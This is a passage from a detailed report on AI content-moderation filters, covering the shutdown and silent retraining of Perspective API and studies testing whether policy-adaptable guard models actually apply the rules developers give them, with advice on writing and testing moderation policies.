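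In languages where a filter performs poorly, changing the threshold mostly reduces wrong flags but misses more harmful content, or the reverse. Sabadin and colleagues warn that measuring only wrong flags can hide the poor performance, because a filter that recognises almost nothing in a language also flags almost nothing, and so seems to treat that language's speakers well.

A developer also can't assume that a good fit will last. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked how OpenAI's models responded to repeated requests on contested subjects. GPT-4.1 had not previously refused a prompt about anti-abortion movements, but later refused it in 75 of 100 runs. OpenAI had announced no change in its policy on abortion, so the researchers could only guess whether the company had altered a rule or the prompt lay close to an existing boundary.

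## What the closure of Perspective API shows about depending on a vendor

A developer who finds a suitable filter still depends on the vendor to keep it running and announce changes. Perspective API is one of the five services Hartmann and colleagues audited. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017, retrained it without announcing every change, and will shut it down on 31 December 2026.

### A free service for comment sections

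Perspective began with a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign, as Rieder and Skop (2021) recount in *The fabrics of machine moderation*. Jigsaw concluded that abuse makes people give up on conversations, and built a service to detect it. The service scored each comment for toxicity and for attributes such as insults and threats.

Newspapers adopted Perspective early. In June 2017 the New York Times began using it to open comments on all its top stories, Roberts (2017) reported in Fortune. The Times also gave Jigsaw 16 million comments that its moderators had already judged. Jigsaw used them to train a second set of models, including one that predicts whether a Times moderator would reject a comment. According to Rieder and Skop, other news outlets used that score too, so the Times's idea of a good discussion spread to sites with different readers.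 A former Times editor told them that moderators had rejected most of the comments under a single tag, "inflammatory", and that the paper would have used finer tags if it had known what the tags were for.

In 2021 Jigsaw announced that Perspective was processing 500 million requests a day, and named El País and Le Monde among its partners. Other publishers used it through Coral, a commenting system with a default toxicity threshold of 0.8. A warning that a reader saw about a comment might therefore have depended on Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, Coral's threshold and the newspaper's decision to use both.

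Rieder and Skop asked in 2021 what would happen if Google stopped Perspective API. Jigsaw has since announced the closure in *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It accepted requests from new users until February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another service. Jigsaw says that AI has advanced and that demand for a standalone tool has fallen. Moderation API, a company selling a replacement, puts the announcement about a month before the February cut-off, which would give existing users roughly eleven months' notice.

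### How one company's definition became a standard

*Bye Bye Perspective API*, a later paper led by Hartmann, reviews 241 papers that use or study the service. In 83 of them, researchers mainly tested Perspective or compared it with other systems. In 140, they used it as a measuring tool: 50 to study online discussion, 29 to filter training data for language models and 61 to evaluate such models. The remaining 18 were critiques.

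Perspective was free, fast and easy to use, and Google's name made it credible. Once well-known benchmarks used it, researchers had another reason to choose it, because their results would be comparable with those of other studies. They could use it without showing that Jigsaw's definition of toxicity suited their subject. Some used the toxicity score to study hate speech or political incivility without mentioning that these differ from toxicity. On tweets by members of the US Congress, the score's F1 against human judgements of incivility was no higher than 0.33 at any threshold.

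The paper also describes a circular use of the scores. Researchers used Perspective to label training examples, to remove flagged text from the data for new language models, and then to grade those models. If Perspective wrongly flagged African-American English, filtering would leave less of it in the training data, and a Perspective-based test would not reveal the loss. A model that had learned Perspective's mistakes could even score better as a result.

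### One condition or two

Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make someone leave the discussion.

The people who labelled the training examples had different instructions. As quoted by Rieder and Skop, these covered any comment that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Either condition is enough, and "somewhat likely" is a lower threshold than "likely". *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), a study of how raters' identities affect their labels, reproduces the rating form with the same wording.

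In its guide to Perspective, the forum software company Discourse gives the example of a post that reads "I f*****g love you man". A rater who considers swearing rude would say that the post meets the first condition. It fails the second, since hardly anyone leaves a discussion because of affection. The post is therefore toxic under the labelling instructions but not under the published definition. Discourse says that Perspective's standard model would flag it at the default thresholds. The instructions may not be the only cause, because a model that simply reacts to swear words would also flag it.

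A comment can also meet only the second condition. On the peer-support app, someone might calmly tell a newcomer that most people who relapse twice relapse again. The newcomer could well leave, so a rater who knew the situation could label the comment toxic under the instructions, although it is neither rude nor obviously unreasonable. But Jigsaw's raters saw each comment without the surrounding conversation, so they probably would not have labeled this one toxic.

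A developer who relied on the published definition would therefore have got a somewhat different rule from the one they expected. Jigsaw wrote both versions and had put the instructions online, so a careful customer could have found the discrepancy, though probably few newspapers looked.

### Scores that changed without notice

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues used Perspective to rescore texts it had already scored. They began with RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark of about 100,000 sentences, each split into a prompt and a continuation. Its makers had scored the sentences before September 2020. When the team rescored the prompts in February 2023, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The paper reports a 49% net fall in the number of toxic prompts, but its counts, 21,744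 before and 11,676 after, give 46%.

In April 2023 the team rescored the output of 37 language models in HELM, a benchmark that was then about six months old and adds new models over time. HELM had kept each model's original score, so models added at different dates had been scored by different versions of Perspective. On the benchmark's main toxicity measure, 13 models' scores changed and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place, where first is least toxic. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell three places although its score stayed the same.

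A developer's threshold has the same problem. The makers of RealToxicityPrompts had chosen about 25,000 full sentences from each quarter of the scale. After rescoring, the quarters looked like this:

| Score | Sentences in 2020 | Sentences in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | about 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | about 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | about 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

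Suppose a newspaper had set its threshold at 0.75 in 2020. It would have flagged about 25,000 of these sentences with the old scores and 5,228 with the new ones, a fall of 79%, without anyone at the newspaper changing a setting. To flag as many sentences as before, it would have had to lower the threshold to 0.5, and many of the flagged sentences would not have been the same ones as before.

Ordinary comments would probably show a smaller fall. The benchmark's makers picked sentences by their old scores, so the top quarter contained unusually many sentences that the old model had overrated. The newspaper could not tell from its dashboard whether fewer flags meant fewer false positives or more missed abuse. To find out, it would need to regularly rescore a set of comments labelled by its own staff. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend a similar control set for benchmarks.

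Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group, but said that it could not announce them all and that scores might change without warning. In 2023, users also could not call an earlier version of the model.

### In Jigsaw's defence

Much of the retraining improved the model. The old model gave a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, a toxicity score of 0.87, and the new one gave it 0.01. The score for a question about developing an "IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Scores rose above 0.5 for some sentences with run-together or unusual swear words, which the old model had missed. Slurs and coded language change, so a filter still using the 2017 model would miss a good deal of today's abuse.

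Jigsaw was also more open than most vendors. It published a model card, datasets that other researchers could use, and advice on thresholds. It reported that its model scored "I am a gay man" as toxic, and then ran a public competition to reduce such bias. It advised customers against fully automated moderation. *Bye Bye Perspective API* acknowledges that this openness is one reason Perspective's faults are so well known, and that closed competitors may be no better. In tests on real-world data, Perspective detected hate speech very poorly but still did better than academic models.

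Retraining was therefore the right decision, and the harm came from doing it without notice and without letting customers stay on the old version. Supporters of fixed categories value a vendor's ability to correct a mistake once for every customer. Jigsaw did this for the football club, but the same process changed what every customer's threshold meant. A vendor can keep most of the benefit by announcing each update and running the old version alongside the new one for a few months while customers test their thresholds. Otherwise, the tests a developer runs before buying a service apply only to the version on sale at the time.

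### Hosted services and downloaded weights

OpenAI handles updates better than Jigsaw did, because developers can choose a dated version of its moderation model. *Bye Bye Perspective API* overlooks this option when it criticises OpenAI for offering the service under a single name while the model behind it may change. In June 2026, OpenAI still documented the September 2024 version.

However, a dated version lasts only until the vendor retires it. In April 2025 OpenAI announced the end of its older text-moderation models, and it cut off access on 27 October. An issue report at Drupal (2025), whose free software runs many websites, shows how a project can miss such a date. On 4 December, more than five weeks after the cutoff, a user of Drupal's OpenAI module posted a patch to switch it to the newer model. The patch was tiny, but a developer who applied it would also have needed to check any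 thresholds against the new model's scores.

Some vendors promise to keep a product available for a minimum period after deprecating it. Google Cloud says in its documentation for App Engine, a service for hosting applications, that its terms of service set this period. App Engine does not moderate content, but a developer could look for the same promise in a moderation contract.

With an open-weight guard model such as gpt-oss-safeguard or Shieldstral, the developer can keep a copy of the model itself. That changes who controls each stage of its life:

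| | Hosted service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on one version | Possible if the vendor offers dated versions | Possible for as long as the developer keeps the file |
| Notice of changes | Depends on the vendor | The model changes only when the developer installs another |
| Retirement | The vendor sets the date | The vendor can end support, but the copy still runs |
| Upkeep | The vendor runs and retrains the model | The developer runs it and has to notice when it falls behind |

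The drawback in the last row comes with the benefits in the other three. A peer-support service that downloaded a model in 2026 could still run it in 2030. By then dealers would have new slang, and the model might miss half their offers. The developer could add the slang to a written policy, but only after hearing about it. A written policy also needs its own version record, because changing a sentence can alter decisions as much as retraining a model can. *Bye Bye Perspective API* notes that people track prompts no more carefully than vendors tracked models.

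Developers who use a hosted filter should also decide whether their application will publish or hold content when a request to the filter fails. After a shutdown every request will fail, so the application will either publish everything unfiltered or publish nothing.

### Ten requirements for a replacement

*Bye Bye Perspective API* sets out ten requirements for a successor that researchers could rely on. Five are technical. The tool should have fixed versions that people can cite, a stated definition with its limits, and separate test results for every language. It should account for who is speaking and to whom, and its scores should reflect how much people agree. The other five concern governance. The tool should be independent of the systems it measures and open to inspection, including its training data. Affected communities should help define toxicity, outside auditors should check the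 tool continuously, and no single funder should be able to end it by withdrawing.

According to the paper, no available classifier meets even the two requirements of having fixed versions and a stated definition. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, is trained on data from Jigsaw's competitions and so inherits much of Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen.

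The team drew up the list for research, without building a system to test it or estimating its cost. A small developer could do without some of the ten items, and one could do harm, because a filter would need to know who is talking to whom to tell banter from abuse. People who use drugs may have good reason to keep that private, as the paper recognises. The paper's governance proposals are more realistic than they may seem, because in 2022 Meta transferred a comparable project, the AI model testing platform Dynabench, to the nonprofit MLCommons instead of closing it. The paper asks Jigsaw to release Perspective's model versions and labelling guidelines, but Jigsaw did not mention such a plan in its closure notice.

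### Where Perspective's users have gone

Discourse has been moving its customers to automated workflows in which an AI model makes the decision, and it includes the models in every hosting plan. Its staff had already recommended a tool based on general language models because it could be adapted to each community. These customers now have more control over the rule, but they still depend on models that change. When one forum owner complained that Gemini Flash 2.0 was no longer good enough, someone replied that the model was several versions behind.

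Other companies offer something closer to the old service. Vettly's *Perspective API shutting down in 2026* advertises a "drop-in replacement" that runs on OpenAI's free moderation service. OpenAI has no category for comments that are merely rude, so a customer can't simply reuse a Perspective toxicity threshold of 0.8. The customer would also depend on two companies, either of which could change or end its service.

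Researchers are turning to general language models, which make errors of their own. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared seven of them with human raters on news comments. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that did not contain "you" or a similar word, and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku was stricter than the raters overall, but that does not explain the pattern. When each model could flag only as many comments as the raters had, all seven still flagged non-toxic comments with four or more such words at least three times as often as those with none.

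The bias matters for forums because people say "you" more often when replying to one another. Under Haiku's labels, toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while under the human labels it fell slightly. A forum that switched to such a model could flag its liveliest or most supportive conversations. Haiku did not show the same bias in dialogues between people and chatbots, so the problem may be smaller for a chatbot's filter.

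Developers can send their old messages through Perspective until 31 December and save the scores, along with the date and threshold. *Bye Bye Perspective API* has released scores saved in this way for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. A developer could compare the saved scores with a new filter's to find the messages the two treat differently, and people could then read those messages and decide which filter was right.

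## Whether adaptable guard models apply the policy they are given

A forum that replaces Perspective with an adaptable guard model sets its own rules only if the model applies the policy it is given. Suppose the peer-support app's policy allows people to describe their own drug use, but the guard model learned in training that messages about taking pills are usually unsafe. If the model flags those messages anyway, the vendor still sets the rule, and the developer may take a long time to notice.

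Ordinary safety benchmarks can easily miss a guard model that ignores its policy, because the model can get most answers right without it. A useful test needs cases where the policy requires a different verdict from the one the model would give without it.

### Three tests

In a removal test, the developer deletes the rule that a message broke and keeps everything else. The peer-support policy prohibits personal dosing advice from the chatbot, so a guard model should flag the reply "Wait another hour, then take half." Without that rule, the reply is acceptable and the model should no longer flag it. A model that still flags it is relying on something other than the policy.

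A rewording test changes the text of the policy but not its meaning. Moving the dosing rule from the top of the list to the bottom, or replacing "must not" with "is prohibited from", should not change any verdict.

A policy can also use concepts that cannot have appeared in the model's training data. Patterns learned in training are of little use for such concepts, so the model has to rely on the policy's definitions.

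A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a model that ignored the policy completely would give the same verdicts however the policy was worded, but it would fail the removal test on every message it flagged.

### Deleting the broken rule

In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) ran the removal test on DynaGuard-8B and on Qwen3-4B, a small general model they tested with and without written reasoning. The conversations came from DynaBench, the test set Hoover and colleagues built alongside DynaGuard. Its policies average 13.8 rules, with a maximum of 91.

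When Li and colleagues removed the whole policy, all three systems almost stopped flagging anything, and their F1 scores fell below 6. When the team deleted only the rules that a conversation had broken, the verdict changed to safe in 64% of cases for Qwen3-4B, 82% for Qwen3-4B with reasoning and 36% for DynaGuard-8B. DynaGuard therefore kept flagging nearly two thirds of these conversations, although they no longer broke any rule. A list of rules seems to prompt DynaGuard to look for misconduct, but the particular rules on the list seem to matter less than they should.

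The comparison is imperfect because Qwen3-4B missed most of the violations even with the full policy, so it had few flags that deleting a rule could change. Its F1 was only 26.9, against 56.6 for DynaGuard. Some of the remaining rules may also overlap with the deleted one, in which case a continued flag would be correct. Overlap could explain some failures, but probably not the 46-point gap between DynaGuard and Qwen3-4B with reasoning.

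Li and colleagues also offer a competing guard model, LPG, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses in DynaGuard. They treat DynaGuard as a model that answers without reasoning, but it also has a reasoning mode, which might do better. The probe covers only small models, with 4 or 8 billion parameters, and does not include gpt-oss-safeguard.

Li and colleagues then built a harder version of DynaBench by shuffling the rules in half of the examples and deleting the broken rules from 30% of the violating ones. The smaller DynaGuard-4B fell from 71.8% accuracy to 59.5%, while LPG fell only from 73.9% to 72.2%. Both had trained on DynaBench, but LPG's training paired each example with a freshly drawn and shuffled list of rules. Qwen3-4B improved from 56.9% to 63.1% because it rarely flags anything, and deleting the broken rules made "safe" the right answer more often.

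If a guard model fails a removal test, a developer can add rules more easily than remove them. A harm-reduction worker might persuade the peer-support service to allow advice about smaller doses, but the guard model could still block it.

### Changing the words but not the meaning

Li and colleagues also reordered the rules of each policy, this time on a benchmark called GuardSet-X. Their tests included GuardReasoner-3B, a guard model that writes out its reasoning.

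| Model | Accuracy, original order | Average accuracy, changed orders | Consistency of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.60% | 72.83% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.25% | 77.68% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.70% | 67.07% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.65% | 74.23% | 86.7% |

DynaGuard lost the most accuracy, 7.4 points. GuardReasoner's verdicts were the least consistent, but its accuracy rose, so a developer who compared only accuracy would miss the inconsistency. Whether accuracy falls or rises, a user has reason to complain if their message passes or fails depending on whether a rule is listed third or ninth.

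Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, studied wording more carefully. They tested general language models, rather than guard models, as judges of AI agents, but the task is much the same. The judge reads a safety policy and a record of what an agent did, then answers "safe" or "unsafe". Three annotators checked that each rewritten policy kept the original's scope, exceptions, burden of proof and three other features.

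Language models sometimes change their answers even when nothing in the prompt changes, so Weng and colleagues ran identical prompts several times and subtracted that background rate:

excess change = share of verdicts that change after a rewrite − share that change on an identical rerun

They also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which ought to change many verdicts.

| Judge | Change on identical rerun | Excess change, all equivalent rewrites | Excess change, exceptions moved to the front | Change from strict to lenient policy |
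|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

For three of the four small judges, moving exceptions into a separate section at the front did more damage than changing syntax or vocabulary. The fourth, Gemini, differed, with an excess of 10.4% when the team only rearranged the syntax.

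Weng and colleagues' figures suggest that the judges react more strongly to real changes in a policy than to cosmetic ones, although the paper concludes that they react to both "with comparable strength". A lenient policy changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost all of them from unsafe to safe, while no equivalent rewrite had an excess above 10.4%. The judges clearly respond to the policy's content, but a noticeable number of their decisions also depend on its layout, which matters to a service that handles 10,000 messages a day.

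GPT-5.6-sol, the only large model in the study, showed no excess change, so this weakness may fade as models improve. It still gave different verdicts on 6.3% of identical reruns, and rewriting the policy can't fix that.

A model that does well under one policy may not do well under another. GPT-5.4-mini was the steadiest of the four small judges under the study's main policy but the least steady under a second. Neither policy had hundreds of clauses, as a large platform's might.

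Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, reworded the instructions given to four small general-purpose models on three moderation benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs, the model's main type of error, either flagging harmless content or missing harmful content, stayed the same. The amount of error was less stable. On one benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 97% of the harmless prompts under the original wording and 49% under the new one.

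Hu also swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", which reversed the direction of error in four combinations. In the most extreme case, OLMo-2-7B went from missing 80% of descriptions of immoral acts to missing 2%, while its wrong flags rose from 3% to 73%. Hu used one general instruction instead of developers' policies, and much better models now exist. But a developer who prompts a small general model with "label 1" and "label 0" should check whether the choice of labels affects the results.

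### Rules with exceptions and invented concepts

In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested ten frontier models and five guard models on 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies. The easiest policies contain about 16 rules that a model can check independently of one another. The middle policies have about 29 rules, including exceptions that can excuse a violation and conditions that can make otherwise acceptable conduct a violation. In the peer-support app, an exception might let the chatbot repeat a dose that a volunteer has approved. The hardest policies have about 33 rules, with the same kinds of exceptions and conditions expressed through a fictional framework that has its own vocabulary.

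A model has to name every rule that a conversation breaks, usually five to seven, and no others. In one version of the test, the model reads the whole policy at once, and in the other, it judges one rule at a time with the relevant context already arranged for it. DynaGuard cannot return a list of broken rules, so it took only the rule-by-rule version. The table gives the share of conversations for which the full list was exactly right.

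| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, rule by rule | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, rule by rule | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| DynaGuard-8B, rule by rule | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

GPT-5.5 scored best overall on a measure that gives credit for near misses, although Claude Opus 4.7 got slightly more lists exactly right at the easiest and hardest levels.

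An exact list is a demanding standard, since one mistake makes it wrong. If a model judged each rule correctly 96% of the time and its errors were unrelated, it would get all 16 rules right in 0.96<sup>16</sup> ≈ 52% of conversations and all 29 right in 0.96<sup>29</sup> ≈ 31%. GPT-5.5's scores of 54.0% and 35.3% are close to these, so the drop between them may come mostly from the longer policies. With 33 rules, this hypothetical model would still score about 26%, twice GPT-5.5's score with invented concepts, so GPT-5.5 seems to have difficulty with unfamiliar definitions. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b has trouble even before invented concepts are introduced, because its score of 2.0% is far below what longer policies alone would produce.

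A careful human reader would avoid many of the mistakes. When rules were independent, models matched words in the conversation to words in a rule without checking who was speaking or whether the speaker was rejecting the idea. On the peer-support app, a model could flag a chatbot for quoting a dealer's claim to contradict it. When rules had exceptions, models often relied on one phrase that seemed to trigger the exception and overlooked context that ruled it out.

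SafePyramid probably makes guard models look worse than they would in an ordinary filter. An application that only blocks or passes messages doesn't need a full list of broken rules, and few real policies use terms as strange as those in the fictional ones. Language models also wrote the conversations and policies and voted on the labels. Human experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they checked, so some of the guard models' apparent mistakes may be labeling errors. Stronger frontier models have also come out since. But an application needs to identify the right rule to explain to a user why it blocked a message, and a filter that reaches the correct verdict for the wrong reason may misjudge the next message.

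### Where adaptable guards do well

Other benchmarks are more encouraging. In Hoover and colleagues' own tests on DynaBench, DynaGuard-8B had an F1 score of 73.1, compared with 70.1 for GPT-4o-mini and 13.1 for Llama Guard 3. None of the rules in the test had appeared in DynaGuard's training, so it couldn't have achieved this score by memorizing them.

Training a model to use supplied policies also makes a large difference. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave DynaBench's policies to Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, which has fixed categories, and it caught 2% of the violations. AdaGuard-8B, which they trained from the same model, caught 75%. Their training data includes pairs in which an AI agent does the same thing under two policies, one that permits it and one that doesn't, which teaches almost exactly the skill that the removal test measures.

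Mistral's team tested Shieldstral on an adaptability benchmark of 52 detailed categories, designed separately from the model's training categories. Each test case pairs a text that fits a category with one that fits a close neighbour. One text might describe a beating and the other a kidnapping, and the guard model has to say whether each one describes deliberate physical harm. According to *Shieldstral*, the model reached an F1 of 91.3 on this benchmark, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, nearly seven times its size, reached 94.1.

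The paper also reports results on a related validation set, where the base model never flagged anything. Training on public safety data alone raised its F1 to 61.1, and adding the generated pairs of neighbouring categories raised it to 84.4.

These scores don't contradict the removal test, because they measure something different. Mistral's benchmark applies the same question to different texts, so a model can score well by relying on the ordinary meanings of physical harm and kidnapping. The removal test changes the rules for the same text, so the model has to allow something it would normally flag. Shieldstral also answers one short question at a time, while DynaGuard had to detect that one rule was missing from a list of about fourteen.

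DynaGuard's training may have encouraged the habit as well. Language models wrote its training conversations to fit particular policies, and in some of them a user pushes the chatbot to break a rule. A model could learn that conversations that sound like this usually contain a violation, and do well on similar new ones without checking every rule. CoPE's developers had tried to prevent such shortcuts by training it on policies that contradict one another.

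The results for AdaGuard and DynaGuard also depend heavily on who made the test. AdaGuard's team made the AdaptiveSafety benchmark, which covers records of what AI agents did under policies of 1 to 100 rules.

| Model | Accuracy on AdaptiveSafety | Accuracy on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 83.1% |

Each guard model beats the other on its own team's benchmark and does markedly worse on the other team's. DynaGuard's 64.1% on AdaptiveSafety is not far above the 50% that guessing would give, since half of the examples are violations. AdaGuard stayed accurate with long policies, scoring 88.4% on those with more than 50 rules, but it missed 18% of violations across the benchmark. Feng and colleagues say that their DynaBench result does not establish that the model transfers to new kinds of policy without further training.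 A developer's own policy is usually unlike those in either benchmark, and performance on a real platform can fall far short of a good benchmark result, as Shieldstral's 34% flag rate on Bluesky posts shows.

### Whether reasoning helps

Reasoning before the verdict usually helps, especially when the policy is complicated. It raised Qwen3-4B's success on the removal test from 64% to 82% and made its verdicts more consistent when the rules were reordered. On SafePyramid, Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 at low and very high reasoning effort, using the measure that gives credit for near misses. Extra effort made little difference when the rules were independent, but it added 5.5 points when the policy had exceptions and conditions and 14.5 points when it had invented concepts.

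But a model can reason at length and still apply the policy badly. GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning, but its verdicts were the least consistent in Li and colleagues' reordering test. gpt-oss-safeguard also reasons, yet it almost never found the full list of broken rules when a policy had exceptions. Reasoning raised DynaGuard-8B's F1 score on DynaBench only from 72.5 to 73.1. How well a model applies a policy probably depends as much on what it has learned to reason about as on whether it reasons.

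Reasoning is also slow. In Li and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B took about a quarter of a second per case without reasoning and more than eight seconds with it. To reduce this delay, LPG replaces the written reasoning with ten internal steps that produce no text, and it took about three quarters of a second. On the altered DynaBench, LPG was about 4 points more accurate than a version trained on the same data without these steps, and about 1 point less accurate than a version with full written reasoning. LPG names the rule it flags as broken, but it leaves no reasoning for a developer to read.

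### Whether to check one rule at a time

Splitting the policy into separate checks helped gpt-oss-safeguard-120b far more than it helped GPT-5.5. The safeguard model's exact score on policies with exceptions rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. It can evidently apply many of these rules but has trouble finding and combining them in a long document. Hoover and colleagues had GPT-4o label DynaGuard's training data one rule at a time for the same reason.

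Separate checks also make it easier to remove a rule. If each rule has its own question, deleting the rule deletes the question, so the guard model no longer checks for that rule. Shieldstral is designed to work this way.

The method has costs. A policy of 14 rules needs 14 checks of every message, and wrong flags add up. If each check wrongly flags 2% of acceptable messages and the errors are unrelated, the app will flag

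1 − 0.98<sup>14</sup> ≈ 25%

of its acceptable messages. Someone also has to put each exception next to the rule it modifies, as Zhang and colleagues had done before the models saw the policies. And the method can't rescue a weak model, since DynaGuard found almost no complete lists even with one rule at a time.

### Policies that current guards can apply

Adaptable guard models are most reliable when a rule is short, stands alone, uses words in their ordinary sense and prohibits something recognisable. The peer-support app's question of whether a message offers, requests or arranges the supply of a drug is one such rule. A developer can reasonably expect a good guard model to follow it most of the time, although the model may misjudge messages that use slang.

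There is weaker evidence that adaptable guard models can apply a long policy with exceptions scattered through it, or one that gives familiar words a special meaning. The peer-support policy is a mild example of the second kind. It treats "take half" from the chatbot as a violation and "don't take more" as acceptable, though both would ordinarily count as advice about a dose. A large reasoning model would probably manage that distinction, but a small model that gives an instant verdict might not.

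It is hardest for a developer to get a guard model to allow content that it was strongly trained to block. Suppose the service decides to allow advice about smaller doses and deletes the question about dosing from its policy. The policy may still ask whether a reply encourages drug use, and the guard model may answer yes to "take half" because its training examples treated such replies as encouragement. The vendor's training would then block a reply the service meant to allow, even though the developer wrote every question.

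## What it takes for a developer to write and test a policy

Even a guard model that applied every policy faithfully would need a good policy. OpenAI acknowledges that experienced teams often struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, because doing so requires both knowledge of the subject and a deep understanding of AI. A peer-support service, for example, probably has staff who know a great deal about drugs but have never written a prompt for a classifier.

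### From a rule to a draft

The developer starts by stating the rule and the form of answer the model should give. *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, an independent tutorial that summarises OpenAI's prompting guide, recommends much the same layout as LM Studio's template, with four to six short borderline examples. It advises against words like "generally" and "usually", and suggests sending ambiguous cases to a person. The model can handle a policy of about 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but early testing suggested that 400 to 600 worked best. The illustrative policy for the peer-support app has about 160 words, or roughly 200 tokens, and only two examples, so the developer could add to it.

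With Shieldstral, the developer also has to decide how much to cover in one question. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* gives the example of a message that calls someone an idiot and warns that they will get what's coming to them. When each category has its own question, Shieldstral scores the message 0.998 for harassment, 0.798 for threats and 0.007 for hate speech. A single question covering all three would probably have flagged the message too, but without showing which categories applied.

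Another of Mistral's examples, in which a chatbot answers a user in distress, is close to the peer-support app. The instruction requires the reply to provide crisis resources without giving clinical advice, but the question covers only whether the reply fails to provide those resources or gives harmful advice. A reply that provides the resources but also suggests asking for a particular antidepressant breaks the instruction, yet the model could reasonably answer "no". A developer who cares about clinical advice should add a separate question about it.

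### Repairing one clause

The peer-support policy also has a gap. It prohibits the chatbot from giving personal dosing advice, which it defines as telling someone how much of a drug to take or when to take more, but it permits advice not to take more. A reply such as "Don't take any more for at least three hours" advises the user not to take more but also tells them when they can, so two careful readers could label it differently.

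Better wording can't settle this until the service decides what it wants. One drug worker might argue that a waiting time protects people who would otherwise take the second pill now. Another might answer that users will hear a promise that the pill is safe after three hours. If the service accepts the objection, the clause could read:

> Personal dosing advice gives an amount of a drug to take or a time after which someone can take more. Advice to stop counts only if it gives such a time. For example, "Please don't take any more" is labeled 0, and "Don't take any more for three hours" is labeled 1.

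The fix creates a new borderline case, because "Don't take any more tonight" arguably names a time too. The service could add that reply as an example or send such replies to a volunteer. It can't keep adding exceptions indefinitely, because current guard models have trouble with long policies that contain many of them.

### Labelling messages and counting errors

The developer then needs messages with trusted labels to test the draft. OpenAI supplies such a "golden set" with its sample policy, but the peer-support service would have to make its own. If two staff members label the same messages independently, their disagreements will reveal unclear clauses before the service runs any model. At half a minute per message, labeling 500 messages would take each of them about four hours.

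A random sample is a poor way to find violations. If one message in 100 breaks the rules, 500 random messages will contain about five, so staff have to look for more in user reports or write some themselves. They need many, because a model that misses one violation in ten still has about a 4% chance (0.9<sup>30</sup>) of catching all 30 in a test. Ruling out a 1% miss rate with similar confidence takes about 300 test violations.

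Random messages are much better for measuring wrong flags, since nearly all of them are acceptable. The developer should check both kinds of error after every revision. The new dosing clause, for example, might catch more bad advice but also make the model flag any reply that mentions hours, including a harmless explanation that some pills work slowly. It also helps to set aside some labelled messages for a final test, because a policy rewritten fifty times against the same 500 messages is likely to suit those messages better than new ones.

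### When only the format changes

Rewording a policy can change a model's verdicts even when the developer doesn't mean to change the rule. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García et al., 2025), a paper by Spotify researchers, tested this on 2,115 playlist requests that moderators at a music platform had labelled. Given the same policies in several styles, GPT-4o-mini was most accurate with a version that used bullet points and sections, and least accurate with a wordy one. In a separate test, adding facts and examples to very short policies raised average accuracy, though some categories gained more than others. This suggests that adding information to a policy improves accuracy, but using more words to say the same thing reduces it.

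A concise version of a policy and one with altered punctuation had almost the same accuracy, 78.97% and 78.90%, but produced different verdicts on some requests. Two versions that are each wrong about 21% of the time could disagree on up to 42% of requests if their errors never overlapped. A developer who makes small edits to a policy should compare the old and new verdicts request by request.

Larger models were less sensitive to prompt style, but even with the most capable models in the study, two styles with nearly equal overall accuracy differed by about five points in accuracy on hate speech. The researchers wrote these prompts for the experiment, not for a live service, and the models are now old.

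To track such changes, Palla and colleagues propose a "prompt genealogy", a record of each change to a prompt and the reason for it. They acknowledge that documenting every small edit would be a burden. The peer-support service could record only the full text of each policy it has used, its dates, the model version, the threshold, the test results and a line on the reason for any change. If a user complains in March about a decision made in January, staff can look up the rule that applied.

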